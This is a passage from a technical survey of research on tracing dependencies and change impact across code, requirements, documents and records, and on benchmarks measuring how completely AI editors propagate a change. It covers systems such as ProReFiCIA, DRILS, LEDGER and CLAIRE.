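The models in katIA could not open the project's files, but coding agents usually search the code themselves. They mostly search for keywords, so they can miss connections between pieces of code that share few words. In *How Much Static Structure Do Code Agents Need*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether writing these connections into the code as comments helps agents. In the log example, a comment above delete_old_logs would list nightly_job as a caller. The researchers chose comments because, in a small pilot, agents had rarely used an optional tool for looking up calls.

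The agent, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.1-codex, read a bug report and had to find the functions that needed fixing. It succeeded if its first five suggestions included all of them. This task differs from predicting the effects of a known change.

| | Without comments | With calls, imports and inheritance |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 274 tasks from SWE-bench Lite | 83.2% | 85.4% |
| Success on 500 tasks from SWE-bench Verified | 61.9% | 63.1% |
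| Average tool calls per task, Lite | 35.3 | 33.7 |
| Average tool calls per task, Verified | 42.4 | 40.9 |

The gains are small, and the comments gave the model 9% to 10% more text to read. The comments had a clearer effect on consistency, with the standard deviation of the success rate falling from about 4.3 to 2.2 percentage points over ten runs of 50 Lite tasks. In choosing these tasks, Lin and colleagues gave priority to ones where the comments had already changed the result, so the effect may be smaller on ordinary tasks.

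More detailed comments also showed where the code uses settings and how values pass between functions, which an agent would need to know to trace a change to log_retention_days. These comments helped with 3 of the Lite tasks and 15 of the Verified tasks, in which the relevant dependencies were implicit. But overall, the agent was no more accurate on Lite with them than with the simpler comments, and they required 19% more input text. In large projects, long lists of calls could also draw the agent towards widely used helper functions unrelated to the bug. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend the simpler comments by default and, in large projects, comments that list only what uses each item.

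### Predicting effects between requirements

Requirements are written statements of what a system must do, so they depend on each other much as the company's policy and its audit procedure do. In *LLM-Driven Cost-Effective Requirements Change Impact Analysis* (2026), Etezadi, Abualhaija and colleagues tested ProReFiCIA, a system they first posted in November 2025, on 192 requirements for a satellite data-link system.

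One proposed change replaces SNMP, an older protocol for managing networks, with a newer technology. A requirement about network management needs an update even though it may not mention SNMP. Another requirement mentions SNMP only as a way to work with outside systems, so it stays the same. Searching for "SNMP" could miss the first requirement and would wrongly flag the second, the same two errors that searching for "90 days" would cause.

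ProReFiCIA works in three steps:

1. GPT-4o reads the change and the full list of requirements, and selects those that the change affects.
2. It reads the requirements it did not select and looks again for any it missed, because models can overlook items in the middle of a long list.
3. It ranks everything selected so far. A smaller model, trained to judge whether one text follows from another, then checks each requirement against the change. The system discards a requirement only if it fails this check and is in the lower half of the ranking. It keeps lists of five or fewer unchanged.

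The test had 11 changes, which together affected 33 requirements.

| Method | Affected requirements found, out of 33 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 only | 23 | 9 |
| Steps 1 and 2 | 28 | 49 |
| All three steps | 28 | 30 |
| All steps, with domain knowledge | 30 | 35 |
| All steps, in batches of 100 requirements | 30 | 76 |
| One requirement at a time, step 1 only | 33 | 252 |

On average, the complete system found 85.7% of the requirements affected by a change. An engineer would have had to inspect 3.0% of the list, or about six requirements, and about half of those were false alarms.

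Some of the missed requirements took specialist knowledge to identify. One change referred to an "EMC guideline", and the model did not connect it with requirements about temperature and humidity. The researchers then collected the opening paragraphs of 489 Wikipedia pages on satellite topics and had the system add the most relevant passage to each prompt. This raised average recall to 95.8%, with 3.4% of the list to inspect. The system found only two more requirements than before, for a total of 30 of 33, or 91%. Average recall is higher than 91% because it gives every change equal weight, however many requirements each affects. Splitting the list into batches found just as many requirements without the added passages, but produced more than twice as many false alarms.

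The researchers chose the model and prompt partly by testing them on five other changes to the same satellite system. The 11 test changes were new, but the results don't show how well the same model and prompt would work on another company's requirements.

### Adding recorded dependencies and a judge

A later system, DRILS, also uses recorded dependencies between requirements. Etezadi, Darif and colleagues (2026), in *DRILS*, tested it on three car systems, for parking, driving in traffic jams and adjusting headlights. Their specifications contain 67, 31 and 40 requirements. People had already identified the dependencies and sorted them into four types:

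- Requires: one requirement can be met only if another is met.
- Implements: a detailed requirement puts a more general one into practice.
- Conflicts: meeting one requirement restricts how far another can be met.
- Details: one requirement gives more information about an action described in another.

DRILS first replaces vague phrases such as "the system" with specific names, adds background from the specification and groups similar requirements. GPT-4o and a Claude model then separately read each group, the proposed change and the list of dependencies. Each model gives a reason, the place that needs editing and a confidence score from 1 to 5 for every requirement it selects. Finally, a Gemini model reads both sets of answers and decides which requirements to keep.

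The researchers also ran ProReFiCIA on these three specifications, so the results in this table are comparable. They are averages over the three.

| Method | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| ProReFiCIA | 84.3% | 41.3% |
| DRILS, before the final decision | 91.0% | 20.4% |
| DRILS without the dependencies | 81.2% | 73.8% |
| DRILS | 87.1% | 76.3% |

DRILS had an average F1 of 81%. Its advantage over ProReFiCIA in precision was statistically significant on all three specifications, but its advantage in recall was not. The recorded dependencies explain little of the gain in precision, which was already 73.8% without them. The final decision, made by the Gemini model, contributes much more. The first two models together select about four wrong requirements for each right one, and Gemini removes most of the wrong ones while losing few correct ones. When Gemini saw only the selections, without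 the reasons, locations and confidence scores, recall fell to 71.6%. DRILS also uses newer models than ProReFiCIA, which may account for some of its lead.

Using the dependencies raised average recall by about six percentage points. The changes to each system affected only about 20 to 30 requirements in all, so this means finding one or two more affected requirements per system. Using dependencies also requires an accurate list of them, which many companies lack.

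### Why the requirements scores are higher

Models score much higher on requirements than on code, but this does not show that they understand requirements better. They had less to search in the requirements studies. ProReFiCIA's model could read all 192 requirements at once, and DRILS had even fewer to consider. A Java project can have thousands of functions, and katIA's model saw only a short list of neighbours. A model can also identify a requirement by its number, whereas in the code studies it had to give an item's exact name, sometimes for a function that did not exist yet.

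The studies also define the right answer differently. For code, the right answer is the changes that developers made in the same commit. If they forgot a required update, a model's correct prediction of it is counted as a false alarm. Forgotten updates may not be rare, since Ramadhanty and colleagues found overlooked files in almost half of the bug-causing changes they examined. For DRILS, two of the researchers wrote the proposed changes and agreed on which requirements would need rewriting. This avoids relying on what developers remembered, but nobody carried out the changes, and doing so might have revealed effects that both researchers missed. The researchers also included their definition of an affected requirement in the models' instructions, which probably brought the models' answers closer to their own.

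The choice of test cases can make a tool look better than it would in everyday use. Stengg and colleagues excluded 117 of the 400 commits sampled for katIA because they did not contain both a seed and an affected item. In everyday use, a tool would also have to handle changes that affect nothing else, and every item it flagged for those changes would be a false alarm.

The company's document store combines difficulties from both kinds of test. Its dependencies are in prose, like those between requirements, but it has far more text than the requirements studies covered. An engineer can easily check 3% of 192 requirements, which is about six, but 3% of 10,000 documents is 300 to read after a single change.

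## Mapping and checking dependencies between passages of text

If the company had a map of which passages depend on the log policy, nobody would have to read 300 documents after one change. Programmers get much of this map from the code itself, because a setting such as log_retention_days has one declared name. In prose, the same limit can appear as "90 days", "about three months" or "the usual limit", with no declaration that these mean the same thing.

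*LEDGER*, by researchers at Microsoft, gives two examples of how dependencies between passages complicate editing. Renaming a company throughout a document can mean finding "Microsoft", "MS" and "MSFT". Revising a figure can make a distant paragraph wrong, such as one that mentions "the linear scaling shown in the figure" without giving the figure's number. The researchers' system maps such dependencies before an agent starts editing, much as a compiler builds a graph of the parts of a program.

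### Building a map of a document

LEDGER converts a document to HTML and splits it into sections, paragraphs, figures, tables and equations. It then draws four types of edge between these units.

| Edge | What it records | How LEDGER finds it |
|---|---|---|
| References | One unit names another, as in "see Section 2" | A language model picks out the shortest phrase that names another unit, and the system discards any name that matches no unit |
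| Depends | A unit makes full sense only with an earlier one | A language model reads both and judges whether the later unit would become incomplete, ambiguous or undefined if someone deleted the earlier one |
| Contains | A section includes a paragraph | The HTML structure shows this directly |
| Related | Two units cover similar topics | The system compares summaries of the two units |

LEDGER compares summaries using an embedding model, which turns each one into a vector (a long list of numbers) so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The similarity of vectors a and b is (a · b) / (|a| |b|), which is 1 when they point in the same direction. LEDGER adds a "related" edge between two units if the similarity of their summaries is above 0.7 and no "references" or "depends" edge already connects them.

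LEDGER tests for "depends" edges with one language model request per pair of units, so it mostly tests each unit against only the 5 to 10 before it. A 100-unit document then needs about 500 requests, instead of 4,950 to test every pair.

When a request arrives, LEDGER chooses what the editing model will read:

1. It finds the target. If the request names a unit, LEDGER uses that one. Otherwise it takes the three units whose vectors are most similar to the request's.
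2. It adds every unit that shares an edge with the target, in either direction.
3. It ranks these units, with the target first, followed by units with "references", "depends", "contains" and "related" edges, in that order.
4. It adds their text in order of rank until it reaches a limit, by default 1,500 tokens (words or pieces of words).

LEDGER does not follow chains of edges, so it leaves out units more than one step away. This keeps the context short, but LEDGER may miss required updates further along the chain.

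In the researchers' worked example, a user tightens Theorem 2 in a 10,000-token paper. LEDGER retrieves about 1,200 tokens, including passages that call the theorem "our main theorem" or "the optimality guarantee", and the agent edits seven paragraphs. A search for "Theorem 2" could have missed some of those passages.

After the edit, LEDGER runs three checks. It confirms that every unit named in the edited text still exists. If the edit changed any key terms, it flags the units that refer to the edited unit or depend on it. It also recomputes the edited unit's vector and flags "related" units that have become less similar to it. After these checks, it updates the edges around the edited text.

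### Tracing the change to the log policy

LEDGER maps one document at a time. Suppose the company keeps its policy, FAQ, audit procedure, contract template and invoice terms in a single handbook, but the server setting is in another file and would need a separate check. The manager asks for 30 days instead of 90, and LEDGER selects the policy paragraph as the target.

The FAQ and the contract template state the retention period without naming the policy, so they have no "references" edge to it. They also make sense without it, so they probably have no "depends" edge. They may still have "related" edges, because all three passages are about keeping logs, but those edges rank last and are dropped first if space runs out. For this edit, the map offers little more than an ordinary search for similar text.

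The audit procedure may not be similar enough to the policy even for a "related" edge. To retrieve it reliably, LEDGER would need a "depends" edge from the procedure to the policy. LEDGER's test would probably find no dependency, because the instruction to review all of a quarter's logs is clear without the policy. The prompt does mention assumptions and constraints from the earlier passage, though, and a model might interpret these broadly enough to find one. A better question in this case would be whether a change to the policy could make the procedure wrong or impossible. Even then, LEDGER would have to compare the two passages, which it might not do if they were far apart or if the procedure came first.

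The checks after the edit would not help, because they also follow the edges. Even if the FAQ has a "related" edge, the check for changed meaning could easily overlook a changed number. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 embedding models on questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?" Each question had two answers that differed only in a number, such as a 20% stake and a 5% stake. On average, the correct answer's vector was closer to the question's vector only 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. For two-digit whole numbers, the figure was 52.5%. The test did not measure how far a vector moves when someone edits a number, but it suggests that the vectors for "90 days" and "30 days" may be hard to tell apart.

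### How much the map helped

The researchers tested LEDGER on 1,900 editing tasks with six models from 2025, three from Anthropic and three from OpenAI. The baseline gave the same models the whole document. The results are averages over the six models.

| | Whole document | LEDGER |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency after the edit | 56.6% | 76.5% |
| Valid references | 64.3% | 76.7% |
| Edit quality | 67.1% | 77.1% |
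| Overall pass rate | 41.0% | 78.1% |
| Tokens per edit | 1,822 | 1,535 |

All six models had higher consistency with LEDGER, by 14 to 27 percentage points. However, the description of the baseline makes these gains hard to interpret. The documents contained 5,000 to 100,000 tokens, so a model that read one in full could not have used only 1,822 tokens. The paper also states that the baseline modified only the target section, but it says the same of LEDGER, which changes seven paragraphs in the worked example. If the baseline could not edit the dependent passages, its low consistency does not show that the models failed to notice them.

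The pass rates are even harder to interpret. A task should pass only if the edit meets every criterion, including consistency, so the pass rate should never be higher than the consistency score, but LEDGER's is. The criteria also include using little text, which favours a system designed to do that.

Comparing edge types within LEDGER is more informative. With only "contains" edges, consistency was 63.5%. Adding "related" edges raised it to 66.1%, "depends" edges to 70.8%, and "references" edges to 76.5%. The largest gain came from explicit references in the text, which are also the easiest to find.

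The test documents probably made dependencies easier to find than they would be in a company handbook. The researchers generated the documents and inserted dependencies using stock phrases such as "see Section Y" and "This approach", the kinds of phrases LEDGER looks for. The paper describes no dependencies like the one between the audit procedure and the log policy. LEDGER's consistency was also much lower, at 54%, when a task required moving or merging sections.

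If LEDGER misses a link between two passages, the agent may never see the dependent one, and the researchers warn that such errors carry over into later edits. The map can also go out of date if someone changes the document without using LEDGER, and it then needs rebuilding.

### Writing rules across documents

The company could also write down what must stay true across its documents and check them against it. *Making Inconsistency Respectable in Software Development*, by Nuseibeh, Easterbrook and Russo, defines an inconsistency as any case in which a set of descriptions breaks a consistency rule, which states a relationship that should hold between them. In one of the paper's examples, a planning document for a library system treats "user" and "borrower" as synonyms, so the user actions in the help manuals must match the borrower actions in the requirements. Someone who compared only the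 manuals and the requirements might not realize that the actions should match.

A rule can express a dependency that LEDGER's test would probably miss. For the audit procedure, the company could require that

retention period ≥ longest review period + time needed to finish the review.

Unlike a bare traceability link, this rule separates a harmless increase from a harmful cut.

*xlinkit* (Nentwich, Capra and colleagues, 2002) presents a tool that automatically checks such rules in documents written in XML, a format that uses tags to label pieces of data. A user writes rules in a form of logic, for example that every retention period in an FAQ must equal one in a policy. The tool finds the tagged values, tests the rule and links the elements that conflict. This works across separate files, but the company first has to tag the values. A phrase such as "about three months" would also need a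 numeric value in its tag, or a rule that allows for rounding.

Checking rules after an edit can take little work. Nuseibeh and colleagues suggest giving each rule a scope, so that a change to the log policy requires checking only the rules that cover it. They do not expect a large project to ever have a complete set of rules, and recommend adding new ones as people discover them. The audit rule therefore helps only if someone thinks of it before the retention period changes, or adds it after the first failed audit.

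### Searching a whole collection for contradictions

A language model can look for contradictions without any written rules, but a complete search takes a lot of computation as the collection grows. A collection of n passages has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 10,000 passages have 49,995,000. Doubling the collection roughly quadruples the number of pairs, and *No More Free Lunch* (2026) classes contradiction search among the tasks whose work grows with the square of the collection's size. To check a single edit, the company only has to compare the new policy with the other 9,999 passages. The full search is for finding inconsistencies that earlier edits left behind.

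Comparing only passages on the same topic reduces the work. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) built a test collection of documents that disagree, and grouping by topic removed at least 93.4% of the pairs. A similar reduction would leave the company with about 3.3 million pairs. But if the log policy is under "data storage" and the audit procedure is under "compliance", the system never compares them.

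Filtering by similarity carries the same risk. *Privacy Washing* (2026) looked for contradictions within privacy policies and sent a pair of statements to a panel of judges only if the two statements scored at least 0.50 for similarity. The panel confirmed 32 contradictions in one collection and 79 in another. Raising the threshold to 0.60 would have lost 75.0% of the first group and 55.7% of the second. Contradictions below 0.50 never reached the panel, so the number missed by the original threshold is unknown. Similarity scores vary between embedding models, so these thresholds do not carry over directly to LEDGER, but the results show that a small increase in a cutoff can exclude most of the contradictions a lower one would catch.

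Even comparing every pair would not find every inconsistency. Nuseibeh and colleagues prove this with a short logical example, and the log policy provides another if the audit procedure is split between two passages:

- The server keeps logs for 30 days, and nobody makes copies.
- Auditors carry out one review, after the end of each quarter.
- The auditors' review covers all of the quarter's logs.

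Any two of these statements can be true together, but all three cannot, so a model that sees only two at a time will find no contradiction. If the server keeps logs for 30 days, auditors could cover the whole quarter through monthly reviews, or they could hold a single review that covers only the last month.

### Looking for contradictions in Wikipedia

Semnani and colleagues searched Wikipedia for inconsistencies with CLAIRE, a tool that investigates one fact at a time instead of comparing every pair of passages. A language model first splits the text into short statements that each make one claim. CLAIRE then searches for passages that might contradict a claim and uses them to choose its next search. In the main experiments, it could take up to 10 steps and retrieve 15 passages per search. It can also check whether two people with the same name are different people, or have a language model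 explain an unfamiliar term. At the end, it gives the claim an inconsistency score from 0 to 1 and shows its evidence to a person.

CLAIRE reads several passages, so it can detect conflicts that appear only when they are combined. In one example, a Wikipedia article dated the first decipherable Egyptian sentence to the 28th century BC. A second article located the sentence on a seal impression from a particular tomb, and a third dated that impression to about 2690 BC, which is in the 27th century.

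Semnani and colleagues estimate that at least 3.3% of Wikipedia's facts contradict another fact, with a 99% confidence interval of 1.6% to 5.0%. They extrapolate this interval to between 37.6 million and 121.9 million facts. Only about half of CLAIRE's warnings in the sample behind this estimate were right.

The researchers also built a test set of 955 facts, 331 of them inconsistent. On the 478 facts reserved for the final test, CLAIRE with GPT-4o had an AUROC of 75.1%, meaning it gives a random inconsistent fact a higher score than a random consistent one about three times out of four. Guessing would give 50%. Its accuracy was 69.3%, compared with 59.0% for calling every fact consistent. A simpler system that searched once and then judged the results had an AUROC of 73.0%, so CLAIRE's repeated searches added little.

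The test was harder than checking random facts, because the researchers had filtered for facts that looked suspicious. But people labelled the facts using evidence that CLAIRE's own tools had found, so a contradiction those tools could not find might count as consistent. GPT-4o is also an old model by now, and a current one would probably do better.

Many false alarms occurred because the systems lacked context. They confused people with the same name, compared statements about different periods, and treated rounded numbers as errors. The human annotators also needed guidelines for vague phrases, because it is not obvious which numbers contradict "a few years". For the company, a good checker should accept "about three months" as a description of a 90-day policy but flag it once the policy changes to 30 days.

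Numerical discrepancies made up 54.7% of the inconsistencies in the test set. Only 2.7% were contradictions that a reader had to infer, the type the audit procedure would produce. Such contradictions may be rare in an encyclopedia, which mostly states facts and seldom gives instructions, but they are also harder to find.

Other recent tests show how much results depend on the search and on human review. *Policy Central* (2026) tests systems on a police department's policies. Its easier task gives a system one section and 16 provisions to compare with it, including the one from the pair being tested. The harder task requires comparing every provision in one document with every section of another. The number of provisions averages 614 and reaches 13,352. *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* (2026) found that language models flagged 120 contradictions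 in ten privacy policies, but only 18 were real. None of the 18 was flagged with every model and prompt. An older tool, PolicyLint, flagged only five contradictions, all of them false.

Despite the false alarms, such tools can save people time. Semnani and colleagues asked eight experienced Wikipedia editors to search one article for inconsistencies for 30 minutes with CLAIRE, and another article for 30 minutes with any other tools they liked. The editors found 64.7% more inconsistencies per hour with CLAIRE.

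### When to leave an inconsistency in place

A large search will usually find more inconsistencies than anyone has time to fix. Nuseibeh and colleagues argue that organizations should record some of them and leave them in place. In their view, the main danger is an inconsistency that nobody has detected, because nobody can assess its risk. They describe four alternatives to fixing one immediately, all of which could apply at the company:

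- Ignore it: an archived newsletter still gives the old retention period, and hardly anyone reads it.
- Defer it: the contract template has to wait for a lawyer, so someone flags the clause until then.
- Circumvent it: a rule rejects "about a month" in the FAQ because the policy has "30 days", so someone changes the rule to allow rounding.
- Ameliorate it: two documents disagree, and someone adds a note stating which one to follow.

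The researchers saw the last approach in a NASA project for the International Space Station. A flowchart in a roughly 300-page specification no longer matched the text beside it. Reviews of such documents could raise several hundred issues, and fixing them all would have cost too much. The developers added a disclaimer that the text took priority, and the flowchart remained useful as an overview.

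A decision to tolerate an inconsistency can become wrong when circumstances change. The software for the Ariane 4 rocket had a safety requirement to handle all exceptions, which are errors that occur while a program is running. To save memory and time, its engineers turned off the handling of some numerical errors, after analysing the risk and correctly concluding that the relevant error could not happen on Ariane 4. Nobody repeated the analysis when Ariane 5 reused much of the software. The new rocket followed a different trajectory, on which the error did happen, with disastrous results.

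The company could make the same mistake on a smaller scale. It was already slightly in breach of the audit rule when it kept logs for 90 days, and it might reasonably have accepted that. The cut to 30 days makes the gap far larger, but a checker set to ignore this rule would not report it. The record of the exception should therefore include the reason for it and when it applies, for example only while the retention period is at least 90 days. Any cut below that would then require the exception to be reviewed again.

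It is reasonable to tolerate an inconsistency when the likely harm is too small to justify fixing it and the people who rely on the documents know about it. The contract clause can be left as it is for a few days if the sales team knows not to send out the template. Leaving the FAQ uncorrected is not reasonable, because correcting it takes a minute and customers cannot see the company's internal list of known errors.

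## How completely AI editors update dependent text, records and office files

Once someone notices that the FAQ is out of date, they still have to rewrite it, along with everything else that the new retention period makes wrong. Three benchmarks from 2026 test this work by giving an AI system a small change and checking whether the finished manuscript, record or set of office files contains all the required updates. The best systems almost always correct sentences that repeat the old number, but they are much less reliable with sentences that follow from that number without repeating it. None has passed the hardest tasks on linked office files.

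### Sentences that follow from a number

*EditPropBench* (Kruthof, 2026) tested AI editors on manuscripts written in the style of machine-learning papers. In one, a dataset shrinks from 215 documents to 80. An editor can easily replace every "215", but the manuscript also calls the dataset "neither tiny nor sprawling" and describes the experiments as "spanning a few hundred items". Both descriptions are now false, although neither contains the old number.

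Kruthof built each manuscript from a fact graph in order to know exactly which sentences should change. The graph records the manuscript's facts, which facts follow from others, and which sentences depend on each. In this example, the number of documents determines the label for the dataset's size, so the label changes from "medium-scale" to "small-scale". Every sentence that depends on either fact therefore needs an update. A program wrote template sentences from the graph, and GPT-5-mini rephrased them to sound more natural.

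The 122 test items contain 1,907 required updates of four types. The last column gives the results for Claude Opus 4.7, the best model in the May 2026 paper.

| Type of sentence | Example | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Number mention: gives the value itself | "across 215 paper-like documents" | 1,239 of 1,239 |
| Literal qualifier: uses the standard label for the value | "a medium-scale evaluation suite" | 225 of 226 |
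| Implicit: uses one of a small set of paraphrases | "of intermediate scope" | 122 of 168 |
| Free-form: describes the value in any other words | "neither tiny nor sprawling" | 192 of 274 |

Kruthof uses three main scores:

- Local edit success is the share of direct targets, the sentences that state the edited fact, that have the new value.
- Edit-ripple adherence is the share of required updates that the editor made correctly.
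- Collateral damage rate is the share of protected sentences that the editor damaged.

An editor can score perfectly on local edit success and collateral damage and still leave the manuscript full of contradictions. Kruthof tested a simple program that changed only the direct targets, and its edit-ripple adherence was 4.1%.

Implicit and free-form sentences are the hard ones to update. Five systems that directly rewrote the manuscript corrected between 14.8% and 70.5% of them, and Opus 4.7 scored highest. These figures also count 19 sentences that the editor should have deleted. Over all four types, Opus made about 93% of the required updates, because most of them only needed a new number. An average over all types is therefore a poor measure of how well an editor handles the harder sentences. On a second version of the test with all four types, plain find-and-replace scored 75.0%, and four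 language models scored between 77.3% and 90.4%.

When Opus failed, it usually left the sentence unchanged. In one manuscript, the dataset grew from 90 documents to 195, but the revised text still described it as "limited to a focused handful of items".

The scores for hard sentences depend heavily on an AI judge. A program first looks for the new value or one of its listed synonyms, but it recognized only 30 of the 461 hard sentences in Opus's manuscripts as correct. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged the rest and accepted another 295. Many of these were reasonable rewordings missing from the list, such as "narrow coverage of the model space" after the number of tested models fell from six to four. The scoring gives no credit for 17 sentences that Opus correctly deleted. Counting them would raise Opus's score to about 74%.

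AI judges can overlook omissions. In *ChartRevise* (2026), a dataset of chart edits, a later check of each operation showed that an AI judge had marked 34.6% of the edits requiring several operations as done although at least one operation was missing. Kruthof's judge checks one sentence at a time, which should make omissions harder to overlook. On 30 hard sentences, it agreed closely with an independent person about whether the editor had made the change (Cohen's kappa 0.87). However, the sample is small, and Anthropic makes both the judge and the best-scoring editor. Using a Llama model as the judge did not change the ranking of the systems that Kruthof scored again.

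The manuscripts are synthetic, so the scores might differ on real papers. Kruthof also had GPT-5-mini search 199 recent papers on language benchmarks and datasets for descriptions that depend on a number, such as "large-scale" for a dataset. It found them in 74 papers (37.2%). Such descriptions therefore seem common in real papers of this type, but the search did not test how well AI editors would update them.

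### How errors add up

A typical manuscript in the test has four hard sentences, and one stale sentence is enough to make it contradict itself. Suppose that Opus has a 70.5% chance of correcting each sentence, and that success on one makes no difference to the others. Kruthof does not make this assumption, but it gives a simple estimate. The chance of correcting all four is

0.705 × 0.705 × 0.705 × 0.705 ≈ 0.25,

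so only about a quarter of such manuscripts would be free of stale claims. To get all four right 90% of the time, an editor would need to correct each one about 97.4% of the time.

The errors are probably not independent. The four sentences often depend on the same fact, so a model that corrects "a few hundred items" may also correct "neither tiny nor sprawling". If it always corrected either all four or none, 70.5% of the manuscripts would be fully correct. The true figure could therefore be well above 25%, but even in this best case, about three manuscripts in ten would still contain a stale claim.

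A test of formatting in Microsoft Word shows how much the distribution of errors can matter. In *WordInferBench*, Ding, Park and colleagues (2026) reset the formatting of one object in a document, such as a table or picture, and asked people and coding agents to restore it. The instructions either listed every change or left the editor to work out the right formatting from similar objects.

| | Formatting attributes corrected | Tasks with every attribute correct |
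|---|---|---|
| People | 76.9% | 42.5% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.6 | 76.4% | 60.2% |

People and the agent corrected almost the same share of attributes, but the agent completed far more tasks. Ding and colleagues found that people usually made individual changes correctly but overlooked some, and these omissions were spread over more tasks than the agent's errors. An average score for individual updates therefore doesn't show how many finished documents are correct.

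### Planning before editing

Kruthof tested whether models miss fewer updates when they first list the affected sentences in a short plan and then write the revised manuscript. With the plan, Opus 4.7's score on hard sentences fell from 0.705 to 0.555.

With a plan, Opus corrected 34 implicit and free-form sentences that it had missed when editing directly, but it failed on 106 that it had got right. Any two runs of the same model would differ somewhat, but chance is unlikely to produce such a one-sided result. Planning made almost no difference to the easy sentences, and Opus lost only seven of the 1,239 number mentions.

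GPT-5-mini had a similar pattern of losses. Of the sentences it had corrected without a plan, it failed with a plan on 22.6% of the free-form ones, 16.8% of the implicit ones and none of the easy ones. The paper does not report how many sentences the model corrected only with a plan.

Kruthof suggests three possible causes without testing which is right. The plan may omit some affected sentences, which the model then leaves alone. Writing a plan may make the model too cautious when it edits. Or the plan may add to the text the model has to handle. If omissions are the main problem, checking the plan against the manuscript before editing would help. Kruthof recommends direct editing for this kind of work unless such a check is in place.

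This is evidence against only one short form of planning in one kind of document. An agent that adds to its plan as it reads might do better, and so might a model that receives its list from a separate tool, such as the dependency map in *LEDGER*.

### Dependencies that only a conversation reveals

People often build up a plan or an order by talking to an AI system, and the finished record may not contain the reasons for its values. *What Else Needs Fixing?* (Kikuta, 2026) presents RevPropBench, a benchmark for this situation. Its records are in JSON, a text format that stores values under names.

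In one example, a user plans a trip that starts on 14 May and asks for a hotel check-in three days after the start, with a reminder to call the hotel the day before check-in. The record contains only the resulting dates, 17 May for check-in and 16 May for the reminder. When the user then moves the start of the trip to 17 May, the check-in has to move to 20 May and the reminder to 19 May. Someone who saw only the old dates could not be sure of this, because the hotel booking might have been fixed for other reasons.

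The benchmark has 50 such scenarios, including invoices, project schedules and employees' access rights. Each comes in three sizes, with about 10, 50 or 100 values in the record. Kikuta used 10 scenarios to develop the instructions and 40 for the test. The user asks for one change, and the model's revision counts as complete only if every value in the record is then correct.

Given both the record and the conversation, six models completed between 68.3% and 93.0% of the revisions on the first attempt, with GPT-5.4-mini scoring highest. Most errors were missed updates rather than unnecessary changes or wrong values. Without the conversation, Qwen3.5-122B's completion rate fell from 90.3% to 81.7%, and GPT-5.4-mini's fell from 93.0% to 90.7%. Both models could therefore complete most revisions from the record alone, either because they could infer the dependencies from the values or because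 they guessed correctly.

These completion rates are higher than the scores for hard sentences in manuscripts, even though a single error here fails the whole record. One likely reason is that each value in a record has a definite correct answer, often a date or a sum, whereas editing a manuscript can require judging whether a dataset of 80 documents still counts as "neither tiny nor sprawling". The instructions also told the models to follow every chain of dependencies to its end and to review their changes before answering. A user asking to move a trip would not usually include these instructions.

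GPT-5.5 generated the conversations, which may have made the benchmark easier for GPT models. One person checked the answers with help from Claude Opus 4.8 and revised 23 of the 150 samples. None of the tested models was among the strongest available at the time, and Kikuta warns that stronger models may soon score too close to 100% for the benchmark to distinguish between them.

### Choosing one of several attempts

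A model that misses an update on one attempt may find it on another, so Kikuta tested several ways of using extra attempts. Some merge the attempts value by value, while others keep one whole attempt. The difference matters in a hypothetical case where the trip record also contains a passport renewal date unrelated to the trip, and the model makes three attempts at the revision.

| | Correct action | Attempt A | Attempt B | Attempt C |
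|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel check-in | Move | Moved | Moved | Moved |
| Reminder to call | Move | Moved | Left alone | Moved |
| Passport renewal | Leave alone | Left alone | Left alone | Moved |

A unanimous vote makes only the changes that all the attempts agree on, so it would leave the reminder on the wrong date because of attempt B. Accepting every change made in any attempt would correct the reminder but also move the passport renewal. A majority vote would get everything right here.

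Choosing the medoid, the attempt that differs least from the others on average, would also work, because the medoid is attempt A. But if attempt C had also left the reminder unchanged, the majority vote would leave it unchanged, and the medoid would be attempt B. A model that read all three attempts could still identify attempt A as the only complete one.

In the benchmark, each method used five requests to the model. The table compares each method's completion rate with that of a single attempt, and the ranges cover the six models.

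| Method | Change in completion rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The model chooses one of four attempts | +3.3 to +12.5 |
| Choose the medoid of five attempts | +1.8 to +7.7 |
| The model reviews and corrects its first attempt four times | +0.5 to +8.2 |
| Majority vote, or accept any change | −0.8 to +4.8 |
| Unanimous vote | −21.3 to −13.2 |

The unanimous vote does so badly because a single omission blocks a correct change. If each of the five attempts has an independent 90% chance of including a required update, all five include it only 59% of the time. Requiring agreement prevents many unnecessary edits, but missed updates were already the more common error.

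Keeping a whole attempt also preserves values that the model computed together. Suppose one attempt corrects both the subtotal and the total of an invoice, while another corrects only the subtotal. A unanimous vote would combine the new subtotal with the old total. Choosing the first attempt would keep both correct values.

Kikuta recommends making three attempts and having the model choose one, which took 2.1 to 5.6 times as long as a single attempt. Choosing the medoid, the attempt most similar to the others, took 1.1 to 1.4 times as long, because the three attempts can run at the same time and a simple program can compare them. Most of the improvement came within four or five requests. If every attempt misses the same update, choosing among them won't fix the omission.

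### Checking every decision again

Newer models can update small records almost perfectly if they recheck everything after each change. *When Facts Change, Which Decisions Break?* (Retinraj, 2026) tested GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol in November on 120 computer-generated plans for purchasing, scheduling and allocating resources. Each plan averaged about 15 decisions, such as which supplier to use and who must approve the purchase. The facts changed four times, and the model had to update the plan after each change. A plan counted as correct only if all its decisions were correct.

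Retinraj compared full rechecking with ways of limiting what the model looked at. In one, the model recorded the facts and earlier decisions that each decision depended on, and later reviewed only the decisions that the record linked to a change.

| What the model used to update the plan | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| All current facts, rechecking every decision | 99.4% | 100% |
| A running summary of the facts, rechecking every decision | 61.1% | 99.6% |
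| Its own record of dependencies | 87.6% | 73.3% |
| A correct record of dependencies from the benchmark | 98.0% | 100% |

The models did well with the correct record, so most of the errors in the third row came from gaps in the records they had made themselves. For example, a model could correctly establish that supplier A met the requirements without reading about suppliers B and C, and its record would then connect the decision only to supplier A. When A later became unsuitable, the model lacked the facts it needed to choose a replacement.

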